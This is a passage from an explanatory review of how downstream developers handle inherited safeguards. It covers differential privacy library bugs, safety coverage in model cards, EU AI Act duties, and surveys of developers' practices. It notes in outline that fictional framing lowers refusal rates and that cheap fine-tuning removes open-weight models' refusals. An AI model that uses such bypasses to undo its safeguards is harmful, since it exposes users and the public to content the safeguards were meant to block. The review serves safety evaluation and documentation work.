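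Dibia and colleagues conclude that all 18 participants completed the tasks correctly, which seems generous because 13 of them had the wrong contribution limit. Their results fit those of Song and colleagues, who found that nearly all participants mentioned ε but many left out bounds. People learn that ε controls privacy before they learn that its value is meaningless if the sensitivity is wrong.

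### Opacus and faults that users can't see

None of these three studies observed anyone using Opacus, a library for training PyTorch models with differential privacy. Ngong and colleagues deliberately left out machine learning tools. Opacus is probably closer than the tools studied to what a downstream developer would need, for example to fine-tune a shop's chatbot on customers' conversations without letting the model reveal too much about any one customer. Opacus limits how much each training example can affect each update to the weights, then adds noise to the update.

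In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited the code of 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Their tool runs a program on two neighbouring datasets with the same random numbers, and makes each noise-adding step in the second run return its output from the first. If anything else that should be independent of the data still differs between the runs, private information has leaked into it. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noise-adding step differ by more than the declared sensitivity.

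In Opacus, the fault was in make_private, the function that prepares a model for private training. It uses the exact number of training examples to work out the expected batch size. The training method in Opacus assumes that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one person's record. Under that definition the number of examples is private, so using it is a leak. If neighbouring datasets instead differed by replacing a record, the number would stay the same and could be public.

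The leak shrinks as the dataset grows, so it matters mainly for small datasets. A similar problem reported more than two years earlier was still unfixed at the time of the audit. A developer could call the function as intended and still get a weaker guarantee than the one reported. Cebere and colleagues recommend that libraries make users explicitly choose a definition of neighbouring datasets, instead of assuming they know which one applies.

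The audit also found a serious fault in Diffprivlib's linear regression. For part of the calculation, the sensitivity should depend on the feature bound with the larger absolute value, but the code used only the lower bound. For a feature that ranges from 0 to 100, the correct sensitivity is 100² = 10,000, but the code would calculate zero and add no noise to that part, even if the user supplied the correct bounds.

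Cebere and colleagues found no violations in the two OpenDP routines they tested, both of which generate synthetic data. Participants in the other studies used different functions, and a clean result doesn't prove that no fault exists. OpenDP publishes mathematical proofs for its components, which its developers might reasonably hope would prevent such errors. One participant in Song's study thought ordinary users didn't need to understand the proofs as long as a committed person could check them. That seems fair if someone does check them.

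### From test sessions to professional work

Unlike these participants, professional developers may have weeks instead of an hour, colleagues who review their code, and a reason to learn one library well. Extra time would probably help a great deal with OpenDP, because a developer who gets an error knows there is more to do. It would help less with Diffprivlib, where the developer may think the work is finished.

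The participants may also have known more than most professionals. Song and colleagues recruited only through OpenDP's mailing list, so everyone was already interested in the subject. Such people may be scarce in industry. *Lessons Learned* (Garrido, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that one company had trouble finding outside partners who could put differential privacy into practice, even though open-source tools were available. Many professionals who start using one of these libraries will probably be newcomers too, whatever their experience with other software.

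GitHub issues offer a partial check on laboratory results. In *Usability Issues in Differential Privacy Libraries*, Mahankali and Hallett categorized 2,021 issues opened between 2020 and early 2025 across five libraries. Of these, 31.5% involved incorrect use of a library's functions, and only 0.9% were questions about setting privacy parameters. PySyft, a broader framework for working with private data, supplied 69% of the issues, so the overall percentages mostly describe that project.

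The 0.9% doesn't mean that developers find the parameters easy. Mahankali and Hallett warn that people tend to take conceptual questions elsewhere, and interview studies have found parameters to be a major difficulty. Entering the wrong sensitivity also produces no error for a developer to report. Diffprivlib, which let every participant in one study break the guarantee, accounted for 31 of the issues, compared with 469 for OpenDP. Differences in popularity and in how maintainers use their trackers could explain much of that gap, and the lower number is not evidence of safer use.

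In one of those 31 issues, a developer complained that accuracy seemed unrelated to ε for values up to ten million. An ε that large provides no meaningful privacy. The developer noticed a problem with accuracy, which is visible in the output.

Coding assistants may prevent some of these mistakes. Dibia and colleagues cite 2025 research in which language models helped people write differentially private code but didn't consistently produce correct results. Newer models may well do better, but someone still has to tell the assistant how many records one person can have and where the bounds came from.

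The percentages from these studies shouldn't be applied to developers in general. The samples were small and the tasks simple, which is why Ngong and colleagues declined to run statistical tests. The mistakes are more likely to generalize, since experts made some of them too and they follow from ordinary habits of data analysis, such as looking at the data first and treating rare cases as negligible. A code reviewer with the same habits could easily miss them.

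## What model cards tell downstream developers about safety

A developer can't tell from a few replies how well a model's refusals will survive fine-tuning. Unless they run their own tests, they depend on what the upstream developer wrote, usually in the model card. Nearly all popular open-weight models have a card, but researchers' counts of the share of cards that cover safety range from under 10% to about 75%.

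### What a card was designed to contain

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) summarizes the proposal as structured documentation of a model's details, intended uses, evaluation conditions and limitations. The evaluation conditions matter because a test result can mislead without them. The Stable Diffusion safety checker, for example, did noticeably better on real photographs than on the AI-generated images it was made to check.

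On Hugging Face, a model card is a text file with a machine-readable header for details such as the licence. The sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional, and upstream developers often write little in them. The safety checker's card, for example, still has the template's placeholder text, "More information needed", under several headings.

Headings also vary widely. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face model cards, and 97 of those names covered usage information. A developer comparing two models can't rely on finding the same subject under the same heading, and may conclude that a card omits something it covers elsewhere.

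### The 500 most downloaded models

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, by Chae and colleagues, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a card, 425 (85%) stated a licence, and 376 (75.2%) had "safety-specific fields". Only 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with a model.

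*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) collected records of about three million public models and found model cards for 66.4% of them. It did not check whether the cards contained anything useful.

Among the top 500 models, popularity did not predict how much a card covered. Chae and colleagues compared each model's downloads with the number of governance-related keywords in its card and found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation (R² < 0.01). The upstream developer's identity predicted coverage better, with Meta's and Google's cards tending to contain many of the keywords and those for Alibaba's Qwen models containing few. All these models were popular, so the result doesn't rule out a difference between popular and obscure models. But a developer choosing between two widely used models shouldn't expect the more popular one to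 have the fuller card.

### Why keyword counts overstate safety content

The keywords came from 12 risk categories based on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The two most common were information security, with keywords in 288 cards, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, with keywords in 256. It is unlikely that more than half of these cards discussed CBRN weapons.

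The CBRN and information security lists both include every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's "reasoning capabilities" counts towards both categories. "Synthetic" counts towards obscene and abusive content, and any word beginning with "environment" counts towards environmental impacts. A card could therefore register in four of the 12 categories with a sentence that contains no safety information, such as this invented one: "This model has strong coding capabilities, learned from synthetic data and runs in any Python environment."

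The lists also miss useful content. They don't include "safety", "refuse" or "jailbreak" (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), so a card could report that the model refused 97% of jailbreak prompts without that being counted. Overcounting is probably the larger problem in the two most common categories, because the lists for both include "capabilities", an ordinary word in descriptions of language models.

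It isn't clear how far this affects the 75.2%. Chae and colleagues don't define a safety-specific field, and the keyword search is the only method they describe for finding safety content. They also criticize the cards' safety sections, which often give a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining what anyone tested, what went wrong or when the safeguard fails.

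### Reconciling the measurements

Erfan and colleagues covered far more models, taking all 97,940 on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads. For each model they generated an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of details such as datasets, licence and limitations. A tool from OWASP, a software security organization, filled in the inventories from the public repositories. Only 9,555 inventories (9.76%) had anything in the field for a safety risk assessment, and 16.74% listed technical limitations.

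The tool also scores each inventory's completeness out of 100. The average was 54, but this overstates how complete the model cards are, because every inventory got the full 20 points for basics such as its own format and version number. The average model earned only about 6 of the 30 points available for model-card documentation.

Mamirov and colleagues rated how thoroughly 100 model cards covered 11 subjects, marking each as detailed, mentioned only or absent. About 65% of the cards covered safety evaluation, but they found the coverage often superficial. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its performance metrics and the computing power it needs.

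| Study | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards for varied models | Any coverage of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | A safety risk field that a tool could fill | 9.76% |

Differences between the samples explain some of the gap. Most of the nearly 98,000 models are much less prominent than the top 500, and many come from individuals who have adapted someone else's model. Only 5.5% of derivatives of four small models mentioned safety. Publishers who document one thing also tend to document others. In Erfan's data, 28.57% of models with a licence, a declared dataset and a linked paper had a safety field, compared with 1.33% of models with none of the three.

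Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the tool. It found no intended-use statements for any of the 97,940 models, although model cards were invented partly to record intended use, and Mamirov and colleagues saw it often enough to make it one of their 11 subjects. The tool must have missed many such statements, and it may have missed safety information too. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may affect which fields appear. They also found that 99.99% of the inventories had a description, but only 0.22% had more than a placeholder.

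The 9.76% is therefore best read as the share of models whose safety information this program could find. That figure matters to a company that screens models automatically, but a person reading the same cards would find more. The 65% is more relevant to that person, although it often reflects only a mention of safety.

Mamirov and colleagues also had language models score the documentation of 50 models, this time searching blog posts, technical reports and other public sources as well as model cards. Across the 50 models, documentation of tests for deceptive behaviour lost 148 of a possible 200 points and documentation of child safety evaluations lost 116 of 200, so developers who read beyond the cards would still have found gaps in both.

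### A disclaimer and a test result

Two invented statements for the same chat model show the difference between mentioning safety and explaining it. The first is a general disclaimer:

"This model may show bias or generate offensive content. Please use it responsibly."

The second reports a test:

"We sent the released model 500 disallowed requests in English, one message each, using its own chat template with no system prompt or filter. It refused 96%. It refused 71% of the same requests when we presented them as fiction, and 58% of the original requests after we fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary customer-service conversations. We did not test other languages or longer conversations."

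To understand a safeguard, a developer must first be able to find it. A developer can't tell from the disclaimer whether the model has any safeguards. The testers used no filter or system prompt, so their result shows that the refusals come from the model itself.

A developer also needs to know what the safeguard covers. The disclaimer lists two broad problems but not how often they occur. The shop's developer would learn from the second statement that the refusals work well against direct requests in English and that nobody has checked them in Spanish.

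Only the second statement helps the developer predict the effect of a change, because the disclaimer would read the same whether fine-tuning had no effect or removed every refusal. The second statement shows that fine-tuning on polite, ordinary conversations can weaken refusals, and it describes a test the developer could repeat afterward, though the exact effect of the shop's own data would still be uncertain beforehand.

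A keyword count would wrongly rank the disclaimer above the test result. The disclaimer would fall into two of Chae's categories because it contains "bias" and "offensive" (the second category is information security), while the test result contains none of the keywords.

Many safety statements in model cards are only partly useful to developers. Google DeepMind reports "minimal policy violations" for Gemma 4 and says that it ran the tests without filters. The detail about filters is useful, but developers can't compare "minimal" with their own results because it isn't a number.

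### What upstream developers report about technical safeguards

Casper and colleagues looked for disclosures about safeguards that might still work once anyone can modify a model. They read the technical reports and model cards for the most downloaded model family from each of the ten organizations with the most Hugging Face downloads that had released a general-purpose model in 2025. These families included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and Microsoft's Phi-4.

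| Safeguard | What it involves | Families that report it |
|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Keeping harmful material out of training | 6 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Making safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning | 0 of 10 |
| Tampering evaluation | Trying to remove the safeguards and measuring the result | 1 of 10 |
| Staged release | Widening access gradually before publishing the weights | 0 of 10 |
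| Provenance methods | Making copies and derivatives traceable | 0 of 10 |

Even the accounts of data curation were mostly short. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 had one to three sentences, three other families had a paragraph, and only IBM's Granite 3.3 had a dedicated section. Casper and colleagues also checked image and video models that people commonly use for deepfakes. Of these, only FLUX and Alibaba's Wan mentioned safety-related data curation, in three sentences or fewer each.

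These are counts of what developers wrote, and a company may use a safeguard without describing it. Casper and colleagues say their comparison isn't a scorecard. It also leaves out separate filter models, which several of these companies publish.

The missing tampering evaluations are probably the most serious gap for a downstream developer, because those tests could supply the last part of the invented test result above. The exception was gpt-oss, for which OpenAI published a paper on adversarial fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, that paper also found that one way of filtering the training data was ineffective for gpt-oss. A developer who read only that OpenAI had filtered hazardous material could easily have assumed that the filtering worked.

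A tampering evaluation would be useful even if it showed that a safeguard could be removed. Casper and colleagues report that independent testers have generally undone even purpose-built protections within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Including this in a model card would discourage developers from treating refusals as a fixed property of the model.

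### Use policies and the licences that contradict them

Whether an acceptable use policy binds a downstream developer depends mostly on the licence. Meta builds its policy into the Llama licence, so anyone who accepts the licence also accepts the policy. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen on its website but releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues found that the models' cards and licences don't mention the policy. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the top 500, so many developers could follow all the documents that came with their download and never learn that the policy existed.

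Developers who did find the policy would see that it conflicts with the licence. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use, modify and redistribute the work, and its complete list of conditions for redistribution doesn't include obeying a separate policy. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, doesn't allow them to exclude particular fields of use. Chae and colleagues conclude that a permissive licence often overrides a policy published beside it. US courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website links to without requiring anyone to agree to them.

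Permissive licences covered 61.4% of the top 500. The licences of derivative models can be harder to interpret. DeepSeek's distilled models, smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, carry the permissive MIT licence but are also subject to the licences of the models they started from.

Developers can still learn from an unenforceable policy which uses worried the model's makers. But a developer who sees a ban on medical diagnosis, for example, may assume that the model will refuse to diagnose anyone, when the policy is only a rule for people and doesn't change what the model generates.

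### A proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose publishing a standard safety card with every open-weight model. The card would list the other models that influenced its development, including any that generated its training data or judged its answers, because a model can pick up refusal behaviour from them. It would also describe how the model responded to direct requests, fictional framing and gradual escalation, along with the size of the test and who judged the replies. Another entry would give the most effective method of bypassing the safeguards and the effort required. Anyone who makes a derivative model would have to update or replace the card.

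A completed card of this kind would give a developer most of what the invented test result provides. But many entries are tick boxes, such as one for refusing explicit self-harm instructions, and somebody could tick them after trying three prompts. The section for numerical test results is optional because the researchers consider a model's history more important than benchmark scores. That seems the wrong priority for a downstream developer, who can do little with the name of the model that supplied the training data unless someone has also measured that data's effect.

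A more general objection to the proposal is that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, rarely inform the people they are meant for. Chae and colleagues reply that those failures mostly involve consumers, whereas developers are more technically capable. This is only partly reassuring, because technically capable people have made mistakes with other safeguards. Most of the people who overestimated Keras' safe mode worked in machine learning, and experts in differential privacy broke the guarantee they were trying to implement. A shorter card that started with test results and known failures might reach more readers than a complete one.

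They also propose a version of Apache 2.0 for AI models that includes a use policy. This would remove the contradiction, but the revised licence would no longer meet the usual definition of open source, which would have consequences under European law.

### What European law requires

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who releases a general-purpose AI model, called the provider, to write technical documentation, give information to developers who build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers can meet the documentation duties by following a code of practice, which has a standard form covering subjects such as the model's capabilities, limitations and intended uses.

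Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, including the one that would help downstream developers most. A provider qualifies only if the licence lets people freely use, modify and share the model, and if the weights and information about its architecture and use are public, so uploading a model to Hugging Face isn't enough. The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", a status presumed for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's law on frontier AI has a threshold ten times higher, so it doesn't cover most open-weight models.

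A model probably loses the exemption if its licence restricts how people use it. The law therefore guarantees more documentation to developers who use a model with a restrictive licence like Llama's than to those who use one under Apache 2.0. The provider of an exempt model must still produce a copyright policy and a training-data summary, but neither has to mention refusals, filters or safety tests.

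On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers under the EU AI Act to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

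Developers who build on a general-purpose model can now complain to the European Commission if they think its provider has broken these rules. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how. A developer building on an exempt open model could use the channel to report a missing training-data summary, but not a model card that leaves out safety tests.

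Model cards had barely changed a month after enforcement of the EU AI Act began. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and applications and found 1,394 relevant mentions of the Act, 1,012 of them in model cards. About 94% of those model cards contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two long. Some publishers claimed to comply, and others passed the responsibility to users. One publisher wrongly claimed that the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply only above 10²³ calculations, a figure from non-binding guidelines. The search covered only English-language cards that named the Act, so it would have missed publishers who improved their documentation without mentioning it.

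### Should downstream developers have legal duties?

Downstream developers already have some legal obligations. Since August 2026, for example, a shop's customers must be able to tell when they are talking to an AI system. European data protection law also applies to personal data used in fine-tuning. These rules don't directly require anyone to check whether a model still refuses the requests it used to refuse.

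Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider whether the law should go further in regulating people who modify a model, rather than those who use it unchanged. The main argument is that rules for upstream developers achieve little if someone downstream can undo their effect. An upstream developer also can't foresee every modification. If its precautions fail, a regulator with authority only over that developer may have no way to act against whoever made the dangerous change.

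One argument against regulating downstream developers is that they range from hobbyists to large corporations worldwide, so a single set of rules would fit most of them badly and burden the smallest most. Downstream developers may also know too little about the original model to recognize a risk they have created. Legal duties can also lead people to withdraw models. In one discussion that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found, the publisher of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said it had deprecated them partly in anticipation of the AI Act's requirements.

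The law already allows some fine-tuned models to be treated as new models with their own providers. As of March 2025, the AI Office expected this to affect very few downstream developers, and Williams and colleagues wanted clearer rules about when it would.

One proposal is to start with voluntary guidance for everyone and require upstream developers to reduce the risks from modification, for example by limiting which changes people can make. Governments would add duties for downstream developers only where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. These duties might include testing a modified model for dangerous new capabilities and reporting serious incidents.

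This order makes sense for a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers, where it can refuse a customer's data. It works less well for open weights, because the upstream developer can't restrict changes on someone else's computer. This strengthens the case for downstream duties, but the objection that downstream developers lack information is also stronger for open models. The shop's developer could reasonably be expected to rerun a short refusal test after fine-tuning if the original card supplied the prompts, settings and baseline score. Without those, the developer would have to design a safety evaluation from scratch, often with a provider that has no duty to help because of the Act's open-source exemption.

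## What downstream developers say they do about AI failures

A better model card helps only the developers who read it before building on the model. Software engineering researchers asked developers about this in a wider study of how they handle AI failures. They interviewed 16 people, surveyed 86, and compared the answers with 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems. Developers knew that models can fail, but few described doing much about it when choosing one.

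### Who took part

The researchers looked for interviewees on Hugging Face, among users with "PRO" accounts and members of companies and non-profits with more than 50 users on the site. They contacted 667 people, of whom 17 agreed to an interview and 13 turned up. They added five developers from their own professional networks and discarded two interviews that produced nothing useful.

The interviewees had a median of four years' experience in software engineering and 3.5 years in deep learning. Nine of the 16 listed a PhD, and only two worked on safety-critical systems. They agreed to talk about AI safety for an hour for $20, so they were probably more interested in it than most developers, and the study may well overstate how careful developers are.

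The researchers recruited 130 IT workers for the survey through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They then removed those who lacked relevant experience, gave doubtful accounts of their projects or failed an attention check. The remaining 86 averaged 5.6 years of experience in software engineering and 3.6 in deep learning. About half had built between one and five pieces of software with pretrained models.

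The interviews began with the broad term "AI safety". Participants talked about specific faults, such as offensive replies, leaked personal data, invented facts and jailbreaks. If someone brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence, the interviewer redirected them. The researchers therefore used the term "AI failures" in their results, meaning cases where the AI part of a product does something unintended, incorrect or unsafe and causes immediate technical harm. The survey described specific failures, so respondents didn't have to decide what "safety" meant.

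This kept the study close to developers' everyday work. But the survey questions came from the interviews, so the 86 respondents were not asked about problems that none of the 16 interviewees had raised. The study could easily have missed mistaken beliefs about inherited filters.

### Choosing a model

The interviewers asked about model selection as a separate stage, so participants could describe any checks they made. Five of the 16 said they reviewed information about a model's ethics or robustness, for example in research papers or benchmark results. Three looked at the content of datasets, and one of these three would open a dataset's page and "randomly select some content to manually go through".

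Another interviewee recommended reading a model's loading scripts to check for malicious code, and preferred models in the safetensors format. This person could evidently find the safeguards around loading and explain their purpose.

Eight of the 16 developers trusted the companies that supplied their models, datasets or services to have taken precautions. One said that many people choose Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side."

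Four developers relied on popular models, datasets or libraries. One of them trusted safetensors because "you're bound to have less adversarial attacks" than with other formats. The quotation doesn't make clear which attacks the developer meant. This trust is reasonable if they meant malicious code hidden in the weights file, but not if they meant jailbreak prompts.

### Adapting and testing it

Fourteen of the 16 developers tested their models for failures, and 11 described repeatedly adjusting a model or system until the results were acceptable. For example, a developer of speech recognition for children in rural areas worked with local organizations to collect recordings of more accents, then fine-tuned the model on them.

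Other tests were limited. One participant's team picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe. Another team scored replies automatically for privacy problems and sent the low-scoring ones to a person. Both count as "testing" in the results, but a developer would learn far more from the second about how well a model still refuses after fine-tuning.

Seven interviewees added their own filters for what went into or came out of their models. One used Llama Guard on the model's replies, and another used simple text patterns to remove private information.

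The survey asked how often respondents used various practices, on a scale from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task").

| Practice | Interviewees who described it | Survey score (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing information about the model | 5 of 16 | None |
| Examining dataset content | 3 of 16 | None |
| Ensuring the quality of datasets | 9 of 16 | 3.25 |
| Following security practices | 9 of 16 | 3.24 |
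| Working with other teams or experts | 9 of 16 | 3.09 |
| Building a dataset for testing failures | 10 of 16 | 3.01 |
| Testing for failures | 14 of 16 | 2.94–3.22 |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 7 of 16 | None |
| Keeping clear documentation | 10 of 16 | 2.93 |
| Monitoring inputs and outputs | 7 of 16 | None |
| Collecting users' feedback about failures | 9 of 16 | 2.86 |

Testing has a range of scores because respondents tested more often for faults in a model's behaviour (3.22) than for data problems (2.95) or misuse (2.94). Several rows have no score because the researchers kept the survey short by including only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned.

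Documentation was among the less common practices, and it wasn't always meant to help the reader. One interviewee described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for failures. A developer who has complained about an uninformative model card may therefore pass on similarly uninformative documentation to the next person.

### Deploying and monitoring it

Interviewees described fewer precautions after release than before it. One received a notification of every prompt sent to the model and could see each reply, which is impractical for a product with heavy use. Another wanted a dashboard that would detect failures before users complained.

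Collecting feedback had the lowest score in the survey, and 12.8% of respondents said they never did it. The researchers suggest that developers often see collecting feedback as outside their job. But several open-source developers who ran whole projects also released their software "as is" and rarely went back to users' comments.

If the shop's chatbot started answering requests it used to refuse, a customer might notice first, and a developer who never reads feedback wouldn't find out.

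### The gap between awareness and action

Developers' awareness was high on every measure the study used. In the survey, 97% of respondents rated the content of fine-tuning data as a very or extremely important concern, 96% said the same of the original model's training data, and 78% said the same of harmful, biased or inappropriate output. Of the 16 interviewees, 13 raised such output themselves.

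The researchers conclude that, despite this awareness, developers take limited action while preparing a project and selecting a model. They say developers pay too little attention to risks at that stage and recommend more assessment at the start.

Almost all the evidence that developers take little early action comes from the interviews. Too few interviewees described early checks for the survey to include them, so it had no question about how often the 86 respondents reviewed a model before adopting it. Only three interviewees described examining datasets, while 96% of respondents called the original training data important, but these figures come from different people. Interviewees may also have made checks they didn't mention.

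The importance ratings are weak evidence too. Every concern averaged between 4.21 and 4.56 out of 5, and respondents could easily agree that leaked private data is important without having to give anything up. Making them choose between concerns would have shown more about their priorities.

The 16 interviewees, asked about each stage in turn, gave 14 accounts of testing and five of reviewing a model's information. These developers seem to have mostly looked for problems after choosing a model. The description "insufficient" is the researchers' judgement rather than something they measured.

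The incident database is limited evidence about whether developers' precautions work. Of its 874 cases, 50.3% involved unreliable models, 32.4% involved harmful, biased or inappropriate output, and 30.9% involved irresponsible or unintended use, such as letting an automated system dismiss employees. A case could fall into several categories. The researchers take the frequency of these failures as a reason to doubt the precautions. But the cases include products such as self-driving cars, and nothing connects them to the people in the study. The database also doesn't record how many similar products worked properly.

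The study's biggest limitation as evidence about legibility is that the researchers didn't ask anyone to identify or explain a particular inherited safeguard. An interviewee who worried about offensive replies would count as aware whether they knew exactly which refusals came with the model or assumed that the download included a hosted service's filter. Digregorio and colleagues got closer to measuring understanding by asking about specific loading options.

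### Why developers check so little beforehand

Possible reasons include documentation too poor to be worth reading, a lack of guidance on what to check, a lack of time, and a belief that the model's maker has already dealt with the matter. Survey respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that various obstacles made failures harder to handle.

| Possible reason | Interviewees who described it | Survey score (1–5) |
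|---|---|---|
| Poor documentation | 4 of 16 | 4.26 |
| Too few staff | 5 of 16 | 4.26 |
| Unclear or missing policies | 6 of 16 | 4.01 |
| Too little money or time | 6 of 16 | 4.00 |
| Trust in the company that made the model | 8 of 16 | None |

The scores don't show which reason matters most, because the four obstacles are within 0.26 points of one another and respondents could agree with all of them. Poor documentation tied for the highest score in the survey but came up least often in the interviews, so developers may readily recognize it without thinking about it while they work. Trust in a company has no score, and it doesn't fit well in a list of obstacles, since someone who believes that Meta has dealt with a problem doesn't feel obstructed by that belief.

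Lack of time alone can't easily explain the pattern. Developers in a hurry would presumably cut the slowest work first, but ten interviewees described building test datasets, which takes much longer than reading a model card.

Poor documentation gives developers a reason to test models themselves. If a model card contains only a general disclaimer, a developer will learn more from an hour of testing than from rereading the card. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software on GitHub. When information was missing, the developers using the models searched other sites, asked the community, ran small experiments or switched to another model.

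Only 22% of the publishers said they fully documented more than 80% of their models, and nearly two-thirds said that time pressure often or always prevented complete documentation. Time pressure may therefore matter mainly upstream, where it leads publishers to write thin model cards that downstream developers then don't bother to read.

Testing first can be a sensible response to bad documentation. Developers can check a model's refusals by prompting it, but prompts won't reveal that a library has turned off PyTorch's restricted loader.

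Some evidence also suggests that developers lack guidance. One interviewee's company banned any "untrusted third-party library" without making clear what that meant, so developers sometimes had to decide for themselves. PyTorch's error message about trusting a file's source leaves readers with much the same problem. Specific rules do seem to affect what developers do. One participant's company required staff to encrypt datasets before transferring them, while a small team had only a verbal agreement to keep devices with sensitive data in the office. However, neither example involves choosing a model.

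The evidence on trust is mixed. Only 12.5% of the model users who answered Ajibode's survey called a known organization critical when choosing a model, while 37.5% said the same of documentation and 40.3% of model size. Reputation mattered more when they had to verify the model that theirs was based on.

| How users verify a base model | Share of 95 users |
|---|---|
| Information on the platform, such as tags and model cards | 40.0% |
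| Academic publications | 34.7% |
| The organization's reputation | 24.2% |
| Manual audit or inspection of the weights | 14.7% |

Another 11.6% did not verify a model's ancestry at all. Ajibode and colleagues interpret this as a conscious decision to trust an institution and save time. If they are right, trust and lack of time aren't really rival explanations, because busy developers trust Meta or Google instead of checking. The survey's list of selection criteria had no separate item for safety, so it can't show how much weight users give to a model's safeguards.

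Interviews with engineers suggest that sometimes neither upstream nor downstream developers take responsibility for AI failures. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Widder and Nafus found engineers who took responsibility only for the components they controlled directly. *Thinking Upstream* (2023) describes upstream developers who considered their work too general-purpose to need ethical scrutiny, and downstream developers who felt unable to fix problems they had inherited. Feeling unable to fix a problem is different from believing that the model's maker has solved it, but either can lead a developer to adopt the model without checking it.

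The available data rule out only the simplest explanation, that these developers had never thought about AI failures. To separate the other explanations, a study would need to give some developers a thorough model card and others a poor one, with the same deadline for everyone and the same well-known company's name on both cards.

### What developers raise in public

In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) labelled 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face. Only four threads concerned bias or content moderation, fewer than the concern about harmful output in the survey would suggest. Two of those were about moderation, a category that mainly covers complaints that a model is too strict. Another 137 threads were about access and licensing, 121 about running or deploying a model, and 72 about documentation and example code.

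That contrasts sharply with the 78% of survey respondents who called harmful output very or extremely important, but it doesn't prove that they were insincere. Someone who can't download a model has to ask for help, while someone worried about its replies can test it privately. Liu and colleagues also left out models whose discussions were mainly political or non-technical, which may have removed some arguments about moderation.

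*From Release to Adoption* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) found 840 reports about pretrained models in the issue trackers of 31 downstream GitHub projects. It sorted the 915 problems they contained into seven categories, none of which is for safeguards. Only six problems were about security or access to model files, compared with 115 about information and documentation.

Some confusion about safeguards could be recorded under other headings. The largest subcategory was poor output, with 106 problems, including blank images. A classification based on symptoms could easily group blocked images with failed ones, as with the black pictures in Diffusers. Banyongrakkul and colleagues also found that issues about models took 40 days to resolve on average, compared with 26 for other issues.

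Safeguards are more visible in discussions about security. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used a trained classifier to find 312,868 such discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub, then analysed 753 by hand. The total is large partly because they defined security broadly. The most common group of problems was incompatible software that caused crashes or instability.

Even so, they found people applying settings without understanding the consequences. In one discussion about ComfyUI, a program for generating images, a developer warned that users had copied a command that made the program accept outside connections. This exposed more than 1,000 installations to the internet. The copied command resembles the pasted trust_remote_code settings described earlier.

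The researchers also recorded 164 model-related problems in the discussions but only 33 solutions, and 77 data-related problems but only six solutions. Developers typically changed a prompt or added a filter rather than changing the model. This agrees with the interviews, in which participants complained that they couldn't see why a model behaved as it did. It also suggests another reason developers skip early checks, since finding a fault is less useful if they don't expect to be able to fix it. Early checks can still help, though, because a developer who hasn't yet adopted a model can choose a different one.

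All of these studies depend on what developers chose to say. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked at code instead. They searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged for risks such as code that could run when the file is loaded. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in more than 5,000 repositories. One text classifier with over 655,000 downloads appeared in 449 repositories.

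The researchers then searched 1,156 Python files for recurring patterns in how developers used the flagged models. None of the patterns included verifying where a model came from or making it safe before loading it. Developers often bypassed security settings or relied on the library's defaults.

This seems to contradict the survey, in which more than 80% of respondents said that security practices were a regular part of their work or a priority. But the examples interviewees gave were mostly things like encrypting data, keeping backups and storing files on the company's own machines. A team could do all of these and still load a flagged model with the default settings.

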